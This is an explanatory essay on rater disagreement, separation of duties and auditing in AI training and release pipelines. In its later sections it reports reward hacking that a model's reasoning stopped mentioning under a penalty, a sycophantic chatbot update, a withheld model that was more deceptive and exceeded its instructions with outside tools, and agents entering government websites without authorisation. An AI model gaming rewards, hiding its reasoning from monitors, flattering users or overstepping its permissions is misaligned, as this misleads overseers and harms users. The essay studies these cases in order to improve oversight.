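Medical answers from chatbots contain many mistakes that most readers overlook. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, collected 541 medical answers from chatbots and asked medical professionals, students and AI researchers to mark errors section by section. Two or more people judged 1,741 of the sections that made a claim. They disagreed about whether 402 of these sections contained an error, and agreed that there was an error in only six.

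Cecil and Freedman then sent 834 sections to medical experts and, separately, to fact-checkers. These were mostly sections on which raters had disagreed and sections where only an AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-5, had flagged an error. The experts found errors in 84% of the sections and the fact-checkers in 75%. Measured against these verdicts, a single first-round rater had caught only about a fifth of the errors. But when a rater flagged an error, the experts agreed about 87% of the time.

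If five raters each independently catch a fifth of the errors, at least one of them notices 67% of the errors, but a majority notices only 6%. Majority voting would discard about nine-tenths of the errors the raters had found.

The study may overstate how often dissenters are right, because the experts read the first raters' comments before deciding, and a confident but wrong comment could have persuaded them. It may also understate how often all the raters miss a problem, because the experts reviewed very few sections that no rater had flagged.

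### Hateful or offensive

No standard reference separates hateful speech from offensive speech. In HateXplain, a public collection of 20,148 online posts, three crowdworkers labelled each post hateful, offensive or normal. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, found that the raters disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. The test set contained 950 posts with disagreement. On 405 of them (42.6%), all three raters thought the post harmful but differed over whether it was hateful or only offensive. If disagreements were spread evenly across the three possible pairs of labels, each pair would account for at most a third of them, so disagreement was moderately concentrated between hateful and offensive.

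Misreading doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. The raters had highlighted the words that justified their labels. In 58% of the pairs who chose different labels, at least half of the words that either person highlighted were highlighted by both, and some pairs marked exactly the same words. But Muhumuza and colleagues could not tell cultural differences from personal quirks, because they had only three raters per post and no information about who the raters were.

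They then trained three versions of BERT, an older language model, on the posts. One learned from majority labels, one from the proportions of raters choosing each label, and one from each rater's answers separately. All three were right on 80–83% of the posts where raters had agreed and on only 55–58% of the divided ones. This gap is weaker evidence than it looks because divided posts were scored against the majority vote, so a model that predicted the dissenter's label would be marked wrong. More worryingly, the majority-trained model was 71% confident on average when it got a boundary post wrong, compared with 50% for the model that learned from individual raters.

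### Several acceptable answers

Asking raters to pick a winner can also hide agreement. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 20 Malaysians judge answers to 107 prompts about local issues such as religion, language and work. Three people saw each prompt with three answers and marked each answer acceptable or not, so they could accept all or none. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two answers each had majority approval. A method that keeps only the top answer would discard the other approved answers. Chua and colleagues give the example of Malaysia's independence date, which is 1957 for the Federation of Malaya and 1963 for the larger country that includes Sabah and Sarawak.

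However, the 79% is close to what chance would produce. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, two or more would have won a majority on about 80% of prompts. So the 79% mainly shows how readily people accepted answers. Their written reasons are better evidence of distinct viewpoints. For one prompt about a village proverb, all three judges accepted an answer giving practical advice, but two also accepted one that explained the proverb as a gentle invitation rather than an insult.

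Reward models don't usually discard the less popular answer, because two answers that people like about equally get similar scores. Disagreement is lost when strong training makes the language model heavily favor an answer that scored only slightly higher. Strong training also amplifies blind spots that the labelers share.

### One set of ratings, two interpretations

Even within one dataset, disagreement can be partly perspective and partly noise. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful 150 mostly borderline prompts were, from 0 to 100. People who had encountered more abuse online gave higher ratings, while more educated, male or liberal raters gave lower ones. Such traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% with interactions included, compared with about 27% for the content of the prompts. Still, AI models predicted ratings better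 after being adapted to individual raters, so the differences between raters were not just noise.

Ghafouri and colleagues concluded from the same ratings that inconsistent raters change majority verdicts. They simulated the small panels that companies use by repeatedly drawing five raters for each prompt and taking the majority's verdict on whether it was harmful. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half of raters changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11 (7%). Their headline figure of 18.6% seems to be the sum of the two, so it overstates the effect of removing the inconsistent raters.

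The more consistent raters also judged prompts more harshly. Ghafouri and colleagues count raters as inconsistent if their scores vary a lot among prompts on the same theme, relative to their scores overall. But Li and colleagues had chosen prompts ranging from harmless to harmful, so a rater who drew careful distinctions within a theme could look inconsistent too. A company that dropped raters for inconsistency might be removing its most discerning people.

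### Ways to keep the disagreement

A soft label records the share of votes for each option. If two of three raters call a post hateful and one calls it offensive, the target is 67% hateful and 33% offensive, and training penalises the model for departing from those numbers. Reward models can learn from split votes without a new training method. If three of five raters prefer answer A and the developer trains on all five votes, the best fit gives A a 60% chance of winning, which corresponds to a gap of 0.41 between the two answers' scores. If the developer trains only on the majority verdict, the model learns that A is the clear winner, just as it would if all five raters had agreed.

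Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, tested how many raters a soft label needs, using sentence pairs that 100 people had each judged. Soft labels raised a model's accuracy only from 76.9% to 77.8%, but made it much better at predicting which pairs would divide people. Three raters per pair gave 81% of the possible improvement in matching the proportion of people who chose each label, but only 51% of the improvement in finding the divisive pairs. Reaching 89% of the improvement in finding divisive pairs took 20 raters. Safety ratings of chatbot conversations showed a similar pattern.

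Per-rater models learn to predict each rater's label. Muhumuza and colleagues gave each of 106 raters a small output layer on top of a shared network. But they classified new posts by averaging all 106 predictions, which tends to bring back the majority view.

Jury learning replaces that average with a deliberate choice of raters. The system in *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) first trains a model to predict each rater's judgments. The person running it then specifies a jury, such as six men and six women split evenly among four ethnic groups. The system draws matching raters at random, predicts their verdicts on the new item and combines them, repeating the draw many times to get a stable result. Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries for judging toxic comments. Their juries were more diverse than the dataset's raters and changed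 14% of the classifications.

The jurors are predictions of people, so a jury will miss any kind of mistake that no rater noticed. Whoever picks the jurors also decides the contested cases, so a second person should approve that choice, just as they would a change to a live prompt. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) reduces this discretion by weighting raters' feedback to match the make-up of a representative panel.

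Reward models can also represent several groups. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) describes one that separately represents three groups of raters, who prefer short, detailed and technical answers respectively. The 60 raters were simulated with those preferences built in, so the experiment can't show that real raters fall into such distinct groups.

*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that produces 32 possible scores for each answer, without defining groups. Widely spread scores suggest that people would disagree. The spread is only a rough guide, because the scores formed separate clusters on 63% of the answers that polarised raters on helpfulness, but also on 38% of those where raters broadly agreed. It was most useful when the model could decline to judge. When the 30% of harmlessness comparisons the model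 was least certain about were left out, its accuracy on the rest rose from 74.0% to 78.5%. When it had to choose an answer every time, using the spread gained less than 0.4 points.

### Sending divided items to experts

Those results favour escalation, which means passing uncertain items to someone with more time or knowledge. In *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026), two raters labelled each comment, a senior validator settled their disagreements, and a small panel took the hardest cases. The researchers logged both original labels, the raters' confidence and the validator's decision, so anyone can still see where the raters disagreed.

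The amount of extra review depends on what triggers escalation. *SafeTutors* (2026) used three raters in one stage and called in a senior colleague only if all three gave different labels, which happened on 4.2% of 3,600 items. This adds little work, but two raters who make the same mistake will always outvote the third. Cecil and Freedman escalated every split and anything their AI judge disputed, together about 39% of the sections containing claims.

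Experts may not resolve a disagreement either. When two medical experts judged the same section for Cecil and Freedman, they disagreed 19% of the time, and pairs of fact-checkers disagreed 33% of the time. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) describes mental health experts who rated AI safety differently because they followed different clinical philosophies. Calling in a third expert would only show which philosophy is more common. For *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), two oncologists judged 50 cancer cases without seeing each other's answers, and the researchers kept the oncologists' disagreements as data.

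### Cost, small panels and the need to decide

Recording how much raters disagree is expensive because each item needs more ratings. With money for 60,000 ratings, a company can cover 20,000 items with three raters each, or 3,000 items with 20. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) suggests assigning more raters to items likely to divide people. Its models predicted moderately well how much an item's ratings would vary, but they often underestimated the split on items where raters took opposing sides, and those items most need the extra raters.

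Panels of three to five raters are also too small to show whether a dissenting label is noise or a real difference in perspective. A panel of five will contain exactly one objector 20% of the time if 5% of people object to an answer, and 26% of the time if 40% object. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) estimates that it takes about 20 raters per item to tell which groups disagree, with little gain beyond that. *NUTMEG* (2025) proposes a way to distinguish careless raters from groups with their own views by looking across many items, and tests it on simulated panels of five.

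A cheaper way to test whether a rater means an unusual answer is to show them some items twice. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating at least 5% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat, which in their example adds $250 to a $5,000 job. A rater who gives the same unusual answer twice probably means it, although they may have misunderstood the question in the same way both times.

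The last objection is that a system has to do something, but a company can meet that need without discarding the raters' votes. A chatbot either answers a question or refuses, and a 60–40 split among raters doesn't determine which. If the company keeps the votes, it can choose the cutoff later, change it, and see whose judgment it is overriding. It loses those options if it keeps only the winning labels, because that sets the cutoff at half for every item.

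### Which rule for which item

A factual item should get one label, but a majority vote shouldn't decide it when a dissenter has given a reason that someone can check. Soft labels are a poor target for factual items. Since 82% of reviewers miss timing errors, a soft label would teach the model that a change containing one is 82% acceptable. Raters should also mark the exact passage they think is wrong. In Cecil and Freedman's data, the most common overall rating for short answers with an error in every section was "fully accurate."

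For safety-critical items, the cutoff should depend on how bad each kind of mistake is. If letting a harmful item through is 19 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, a company should block anything with more than a 1 in 20 chance of being harmful. One rejection from five code reviewers is then not enough to block the code, because the chance of a timing error is only 2.2%. Two rejections are enough, because the chance rises to about 8.5%, but a majority vote would require three. The cutoff should be a share of the panel rather than a fixed number of objections, because if each rater has a 5% chance of objecting to a harmless item, a panel of 100 will produce at least one objection 99% of the time.

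For value-laden items, it is worth paying for a larger panel and the full distribution of ratings. It also helps to ask raters which answers they can accept, as well as which they like best. Suppose 55% of raters like answer A best and the other 45% find it unacceptable, while 90% could accept answer B. A forced choice between the two trains the model towards A. If no answer is widely acceptable, the company could offer users a setting or have the model explain both positions. Raters on such items exercise what Coyne calls authority, so the company should say who was on the panel and what cutoff it used.

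Real items mix these types. Whether an answer about chest pain is too alarming depends partly on medical facts and partly on how much worry people will accept to avoid missing a heart attack. Whoever sorts the items therefore decides whose disagreement counts. If the person who writes the guidelines treats the line between hateful and offensive as a matter of fact, they will count every dissenter as a careless rater. Someone other than the guideline writer should have to approve the sorting.

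## Separating guideline writing, rating, training and evaluation

Having someone else approve how the guideline writer sorts the items is a small example of separation of duties. Accountants developed this control to protect money, and computer scientists later adapted it to protect data.

### From invoices to computer programs

Suppose a company buys 50 laptops. A purchasing clerk orders them, a warehouse worker counts them when they arrive, and an accounts clerk pays the supplier only if the order, the delivery record and the invoice agree. Someone who did all three jobs could invent a supplier, record a delivery that never happened and collect the payment. With the jobs split, several people would have to conspire to commit the same fraud. The split also exposes honest mistakes, because a delivery of 40 laptops won't match an invoice for 50.

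David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, built this practice into a model of computer security in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). Military systems mostly aimed to keep secrets, but Clark and Wilson thought businesses cared more about keeping their records correct. In their model, staff cannot edit important records directly and must use approved programs. The computer holds a list of who may run which program on which records. Someone must confirm that the list separates duties, so that no clerk can both record a delivery and pay for it. Whoever approves a program may not run it. Every program adds an entry to a permanent log, and regular checks compare the records with the outside world, for example by counting stock. Information from outside, such as a customer's form, counts as unreliable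 until an approved program has checked it.

In an AI pipeline, the records that need this protection include the guidelines, the ratings, the test sets and the weight of each reward signal. Users' clicks are information from outside the pipeline. An engineer who designs a reward signal should not be able to approve it for a production run, and whoever edits the list of permissions should not also train models.

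The comparison is weakest at the stock count. A warehouse worker can count laptops without asking the purchasing clerk how many there should be, but raters and evaluators often judge answers by the same guidelines. When they agree, the company learns only that their judgments are consistent, not that they are correct. Running a program to see whether it works is much closer to counting the laptops.

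Separation can be fixed or case-by-case (security engineers say "static" or "dynamic"). Under fixed separation, nobody may hold both roles. Under case-by-case separation, a person may hold both but can't perform both on the same item. Suppose a company has two cardiologists to write guidelines for medical answers and check the ratings. Fixed separation would permanently assign one to writing and the other to checking, and work would stop whenever either was away. Case-by-case separation would let each write half of the guidelines and check the ratings made under the other half. That uses scarce expertise better, but gives each cardiologist a reason to go easy on the other. Case-by-case separation also requires a reliable record of who did what to each item, which a company won't have if raters share or sell their accounts.

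### What goes unseen when one group does two jobs

Four pairs of roles matter most in the pipeline:

| Roles held by one group | What can go unseen | What separating them costs |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline author and rater | Authors fill gaps in a rule with what they meant, so nobody notices that the rule is unclear. An author can also bend a rule to fit their own ratings. | Authors stop meeting the awkward cases that show a rule is wrong. |
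| Rater and quality checker | Checkers pass their own careless or corrupted ratings, or drop the test items they got wrong. | Checkers lose their feel for which items are hard, and may mark down a rater who spotted something unusual. |
| Reward-model trainer and evaluator | The test repeats the reward's faults, or the team reports its luckiest result. | Evaluators know less about which shortcuts the training might have encouraged. |
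| Evaluator and release decision-maker | Someone who wants the launch lowers the pass mark after seeing the score. | Decision-makers get a summary, which may leave out doubts that nobody could put into numbers. |

Trainers who evaluate their own work can mislead themselves even when they are honest. Suppose a team trains 20 versions of an AI code reviewer, each of which would miss 20% of defects in the long run. The team tests them all on the same 100 defective changes and keeps the version with the best score. By luck alone, that version will miss only about 13 of the 100, so the team will report a miss rate of 13%. If a separate evaluator tested the same version on 100 new defective changes, the version would miss about 20. The trainers could run that second test themselves, but they have less reason to do so, and they may already have used the new changes in training.

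The loss of knowledge is most serious between guideline authors and raters, because raters are often the first to learn that a guideline is wrong. *Google's Gemini is forcing contractors to rate AI responses outside their expertise* (TechCrunch, 2024) describes a case at GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm whose staff rated answers from Google's Gemini models. Raters could skip prompts that needed expertise they lacked, until a new guideline told them to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest. A rater with no medical training who gets a question about a rare disease knows that the rating will be partly a guess. The guideline's author, who works at a different company, sees a completed rating and finds out about the guess only if somebody reads the notes.

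A company can keep the roles separate and still recover much of this knowledge. Raters need a way to report a bad rule directly to its author, because an outsourcing firm that is paid for finished ratings has a reason to filter out complaints. Someone other than the author should be able to see which reports the author rejected.

Separation helps much less with mistakes that all the roles share. Suppose a guideline author, a rater, a trainer and an evaluator each review the code example with ten timing errors, and each has the usual 82% chance of missing any one of them. Even if they work entirely separately, conceal nothing and keep records that agree, on average about 4.5 of the ten errors will get past all four.

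### What developers disclose

OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, describes how the company hired about 40 contractors as raters through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions. To check that the model had not merely learned the tastes of the people who trained it, OpenAI also collected judgments from raters who had produced none of the training data. These new raters preferred the model about as often as the original raters did. Because they came from the same suppliers, the comparison was a good test for individual quirks but a poor one for mistakes common to that workforce.

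More recent documents concentrate on the later stages of the pipeline. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which covers the most severe risks, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. This separates advice from decision, although the advisers are leaders of the same company.

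Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, the advisory group, several senior managers and the executive leadership can all propose changes to the rules. The legal department runs the process and determines which updates are needed. Two boards, one of them at OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, see any material change "for oversight", and the company publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. An executive could therefore propose a looser threshold and later help to approve a release under it, which would break Clark and Wilson's rule that whoever approves a procedure may not run it. The boards and the public would at least have a chance to notice.

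The framework defines severe harm with examples such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, so it wouldn't normally cover a flattering chatbot. It also doesn't cover who writes rating guidelines, which firms supply raters, or whether the people who rate training data also rate the finished model. Its only commitments about contractors are to screen and train them, as OpenAI does with employees. Outsiders can therefore examine how OpenAI says it separates its most senior roles, but can't tell whether it separates the first two pairs in the table.

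### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well as its work. Over the run, the model's solutions showed more signs of hacking while its reasoning mentioned hacking less. They give the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

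Suppose the model committed 100 hacks in a batch of work at the start of training, and that the 26% rise in signs of hacking reflects an equal rise in hacks. By the end of training, it would commit 126 in a batch of the same size. The share of hacks its reasoning didn't mention went from about 11% to 36%, so the number of unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46. An evaluator who tracked how often the reasoning mentioned hacking would conclude that the training had worked well, while one who inspected the solutions would conclude that it had made the hacking worse.

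Cheng also quotes Google's finding that mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a similar run where engineers had hidden the reasoning from the grader. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking, though the runs were small and may have differed in other ways.

Giving training and evaluation to separate teams would not have prevented this mistake, because both teams would have relied on the same text. The evidence used for evaluation has to be kept out of training. If safety staff read a model's reasoning to catch cheating, the grader used in training must not see that reasoning. Clark and Wilson's list can express this rule because it specifies data as well as people, so the grader's entry would leave out the reasoning. Someone who does not build the training environments should then check samples of what graders actually receive, since Anthropic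 made the same mistake with several models without noticing.

### The GPT-4o update and its uneasy testers

OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 involved a similar overlap. OpenAI had just turned user clicks into a reward signal, and it judged the update partly by the same kind of clicks. A trial based on those clicks could show that training had produced what the signal rewarded, but not whether the signal rewarded the right thing.

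OpenAI also had human testers, whom it describes as experienced model designers who had "internalized" its published specification of good behaviour. Such people are well placed to notice when a model departs from the specification, but less likely to notice where the specification is wrong. In this case the specification discouraged sycophancy, but the testers were not explicitly told to look for it, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

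OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as users' emotional reliance on the model. None of that work had yet become part of the release tests. Some people at the company knew more than the testers did about what might go wrong, but they did not decide what to measure. This is the drawback of separation listed in the table's third row.

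The release decision depended on how much weight to give the testers. OpenAI's safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. The company used its tests for deception and false statements mainly to track progress over time. The testers' unease had no formal role, so decision-makers had to weigh a vague worry against good scores.

OpenAI was wrong to launch the update despite its testers' unease, but the choice was less foolish than it looks in hindsight. OpenAI has not published how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine. If they felt uneasy about four harmless updates for every bad one, blocking on unease alone would stop four good launches for each bad one. That could still be worth it, because delaying a personality update does little harm and a bad one reached hundreds of millions of people. A less disruptive rule would be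 to delay the launch for a few days when testers are uneasy, while they explain what bothers them and someone writes a test for it. The decision-maker should then have to answer the testers in writing.

OpenAI promised to let such warnings block a launch, and it also planned to let some users opt in to testing beforehand. The opt-in testing may help less, since people who volunteer to try a new version of ChatGPT probably like ChatGPT already.

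### A model that OpenAI did not release

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra a few weeks before its planned release. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it was also more deceptive and more likely to exceed its instructions, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

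The same trait may have caused some of the improvement and some of the danger. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports Saachi Jain's explanation that the model had become more persistent, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. A team that measured only how many tasks the model finished would have recorded persistence as progress, but OpenAI also tested whether the model stayed within its instructions, so it could see the danger too.

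OpenAI may have fixed the weakness of 2025. It had certainly moved some tests earlier, since it describes an alignment evaluation for GPT-6 Astra that could block even internal use. But the circumstances also made the decision easier. The evidence against GPT-6.1 Astra was a measured decline on two kinds of test, while the evidence against the GPT-4o update was a feeling. OpenAI's leaders were also already inclined to be careful. A week earlier the company had paused training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that agents had entered government websites without authorisation, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, was publicly calling for a slowdown. Separating evaluators from decision-makers matters most when the two want different things, and there is no sign that they did here.

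### Teams under one executive

Separate teams may still report to the same executive. According to Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, which relays a report by The Information, OpenAI reorganised in 2026 so that its safety staff reported to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, and its security staff to Greg Brockman, the president. This account is second-hand, and the reporting lines may have changed since. If it is accurate, the executive in charge of research also oversaw the people who judged whether the results were safe to release.

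A company has decent reasons to put safety staff inside its research department, where they see technical details early and can get the trainers to fix a problem without a dispute between departments. The GPT-4o case shows what can happen when researchers' knowledge does not reach the release tests.

The drawback of a shared manager is that the teams' errors can become correlated. Suppose a training team and an evaluation team each wrongly clear 10% of unsafe models. If their mistakes were independent, both would clear the same unsafe model 1% of the time. But suppose they make mistakes only when their shared boss is in a hurry, which happens in one launch out of five, and that each team then independently clears half of the unsafe models. Each team's error rate is still 10%, but both now clear the same unsafe model 5% of the time. This can happen without an improper order if both teams know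 the launch date and who decides their promotions.

The separation of the training and evaluation teams depends more on a few practical powers than on the organisation chart. Evaluators need to set the pass mark before they see the results, and the trainers' manager should not be able to shorten the tests or change the mark afterwards. Evaluators also need to be able to send their findings to the board without that manager's approval, and someone outside the research department should decide their pay. A company can arrange this even if the two teams share a floor and talk every day.

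Even then, a company that earns money from releases still makes the final decision. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for shelving the model but argues that a private company should not decide whether the public gets a potentially dangerous product. Outside evaluators are one possible answer, but they have their own problems with access and independence.

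The best evidence of real separation would be evaluators stopping a launch that senior executives clearly wanted. Neither of OpenAI's well-known cases fits. The April 2025 launch went ahead, and public accounts of the September 2026 case don't show that any executive was pushing for the release.

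## Auditing human oversight

Outsiders mostly have to take a company's word that its evaluators are independent of its trainers. An auditor can check such claims, but only if the company has kept the right records.

### What an auditor needs to see

| What the auditor examines | Records needed |
|---|---|
| Individual judgments | Each item as the overseer saw it, the guidelines then in force, the verdict, the time taken and a code identifying the overseer |
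| Guidelines | Every version, who proposed and approved each change and why, and raters' complaints, including the ones the author rejected |
| Access | Who read or changed what, when, and with whose approval, in a log that those people cannot edit |
| The whole process | Dated test plans and pass marks, all results, written doubts, and the reasons for each release |

To audit individual judgments, the auditor judges a sample of items again, ideally before seeing the original verdicts. The sample should include rejected items, or the auditor will miss good code changes that reviewers turned away. Each record must also include everything the reviewer saw and the rules in force at the time. If an AI's persuasive explanation led a reviewer to approve a bad change, an auditor who receives only the code won't learn what misled the reviewer. And if the company tightened its definition of a harmful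 answer in March, an auditor who applies the new definition to February's ratings will report errors where reviewers correctly applied the old one.

Auditors of the rating guidelines must check whether the rules themselves are right. Rating the same items again under the same rules can't show this, so raters' complaints are often the best place to start.

Access logs are the easiest to audit because a program can compare every change to a live prompt with the list of approvals. This comparison would have exposed the unreviewed change to Grok's prompt at xAI in May 2025, as long as whoever made the change could not also edit the log. It would not show whether an approver had read a change before approving it.

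Process records are the most likely to be missing, since people can finish the work without writing them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument about risk that aviation and nuclear power use, though OpenAI calls that an aspiration for now. Even a weak document would help an auditor if it were dated, because the auditor could then tell whether anyone had changed the pass mark after seeing the results.

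### How many decisions to re-examine

Suppose that reviewers made 1,000 decisions and let ten defective code changes through, and that an auditor re-examines a random 5% of the decisions. Each defect has a 95% chance of falling outside the sample. The chance that the auditor finds at least one is therefore

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40

This assumes that the auditor recognises every defect they look at. If the ten defects are timing errors and the auditor is no better at spotting them than the reviewers were, they will recognise only 18%. Each defect then has a 0.05 × 0.18 = 0.9% chance of discovery, and the chance of finding at least one is

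1 − 0.991^10 ≈ 0.09

| Share of decisions re-examined | Auditor recognises every defect | Auditor recognises 18% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 2% |
| 5% | 40% | 9% |
| 20% | 89% | 31% |
| 100% | 100% | 86% |

The result in the last row looks better than it is. An auditor who repeats the reviewers' entire workload and shares their blind spot will probably find at least one defect, but on average will find fewer than two of the ten.

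Finding one defect is still valuable if the auditor understands it, because they can then search all the other changes for the same fault. This is a good reason to pay for a specialist. A specialist who recognises 90% of timing errors has a 37% chance of finding at least one in a 5% sample of decisions. The ordinary auditor would need to re-examine 25% of the decisions to have the same chance, so the specialist costs less overall even at four times the price per reading.

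Companies can easily read too much into a clean audit. An auditor who re-examines 50 decisions and finds no errors can say with 95% confidence only that the true error rate is below about 6%. The true rate in this example is 1%, so the audit could not distinguish this team from one with an error rate several times higher. If the auditor recognises only 18% of errors, the upper limit rises to about 32%.

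Sampling is even less effective against someone who corrupts ratings on purpose. If 500 of 100,000 comparisons were corrupted, a 5% sample would contain about 25 of them, along with about 1,000 ordinary errors if honest raters are wrong on one comparison in five. The auditor would have to notice that the 25 all contained the same odd phrase or came from one rater, so the records need a code for each rater.

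### Random, risk-based and surprise audits

Random sampling gives every decision the same chance of review, so the auditor can estimate the overall error rate, but the auditor spends most of the time on decisions that were fine. In a risk-based audit, the auditor concentrates on the decisions most likely to be wrong or to do damage.

Suppose staff consider 200 of the 1,000 changes risky, and an auditor who recognises every defect has time for 50. How well each approach works depends on whether the staff are right:

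| How the auditor spends 50 readings | Chance of finding a defect if eight of the ten are among the risky changes | Chance if all ten are elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| All at random | 40% | 40% |
| All on risky changes | 90% | 0% |
| 40 on risky changes, ten on the rest | 84% | 12% |

The people whose decisions the auditor is checking usually also write the list of risks. If none of them thinks about timing errors, the list will omit the changes most likely to contain them. Reading some changes chosen at random takes little extra effort when the list is good and is the only protection when it is bad, though ten readings may be too few.

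Audits also deter misconduct, but they deter habits better than single acts. If auditors recheck a random 5% of approvals, a reviewer who approves 200 changes without reading them can expect about ten to be rechecked, while one who knowingly approves a single malicious change has a 95% chance that it won't be. Auditors should therefore check every instance of rare, dangerous actions, such as copying model weights.

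Surprise visits matter when people can behave better while they know someone is watching. Much of an overseer's work can be audited without them, because the auditor can choose past decisions that the overseer can no longer redo. Surprise visits are still useful for checking things that leave no record, such as whether a second reviewer opened the file before talking to the first.

### Factory audits in Gujarat

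The best evidence on audit design comes from a field experiment on pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. The most polluting factories there had to submit a yearly audit, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off any auditor who filed false reports.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared pollution auditors' readings with those of independent engineers who visited the same plants unannounced. For soot and dust, the auditors reported 7% of the ordinary plants above the legal limit, while the engineers found 59% above it. The auditors put 73% of plants just under the limit, where a reading would pass without attracting attention. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (then roughly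 $480) for an audit, but measuring a typical plant's pollution properly cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably making up readings.

The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a different system, which ran for two years. It changed four things at once:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
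- Engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time were more truthful at the plants in the new one, so the result does not simply reflect better auditors signing up. Pollution at those plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

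Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each change contributed, although they have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. The changes probably depend on one another. An auditor could accept a higher fee without reporting more accurately, and plants would still prefer lenient auditors if repeat readings were the only change. Some cheating also continued, since auditors in the new system put 39% of soot readings just under the limit, while only 14% of the engineers' readings fell there.

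Auditors in Gujarat could have reported the truth before the reforms, which gave them a reason to do so. An auditor who examines a timing error carefully and sees nothing wrong presents a different problem. The engineers used the same instruments and procedures as the auditors, so a method that always gave low readings would have misled both. If an AI company copied the reforms, its auditors would be more honest but could still miss the same errors as its reviewers.

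### Who audits AI developers

American AI companies are about to hire auditors much as Gujarat's factories used to. In September 2026, leading developers signed a White House accord on independent audits and internal controls. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the accord as a continuation of self-regulation. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that in December OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX each agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by the end of January. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish.

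The RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone et al., 2025) examined seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power and health care. It found that regimes worked less well when any of four elements was weak: a capable body in charge, clear requirements, verification, and enforcement. The accord provides for verification but seems to rely on embarrassment alone for enforcement.

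State law goes a little further. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) counts three states with statutes on the safety frameworks that developers publish. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and report serious incidents, but as passed in 2025 it did not require an outside audit. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that how California implements the law will matter well beyond the state. CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework* reports that the legislature has also been working on a bill about independent verification organisations, outside bodies that would check developers.

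Congress is considering three bills that would create a federal regulator with the power to block dangerous models. Two of them, MONITOR and FRONTIER, rely on independent verification organisations (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). Under the third, the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use or release. Most of the act's provisions would take effect only after 18 months. In September ARI and other groups urged the Senate to make audits mandatory and independent, arguing that voluntary audits reach only as far as the companies allow. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own standards body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026).

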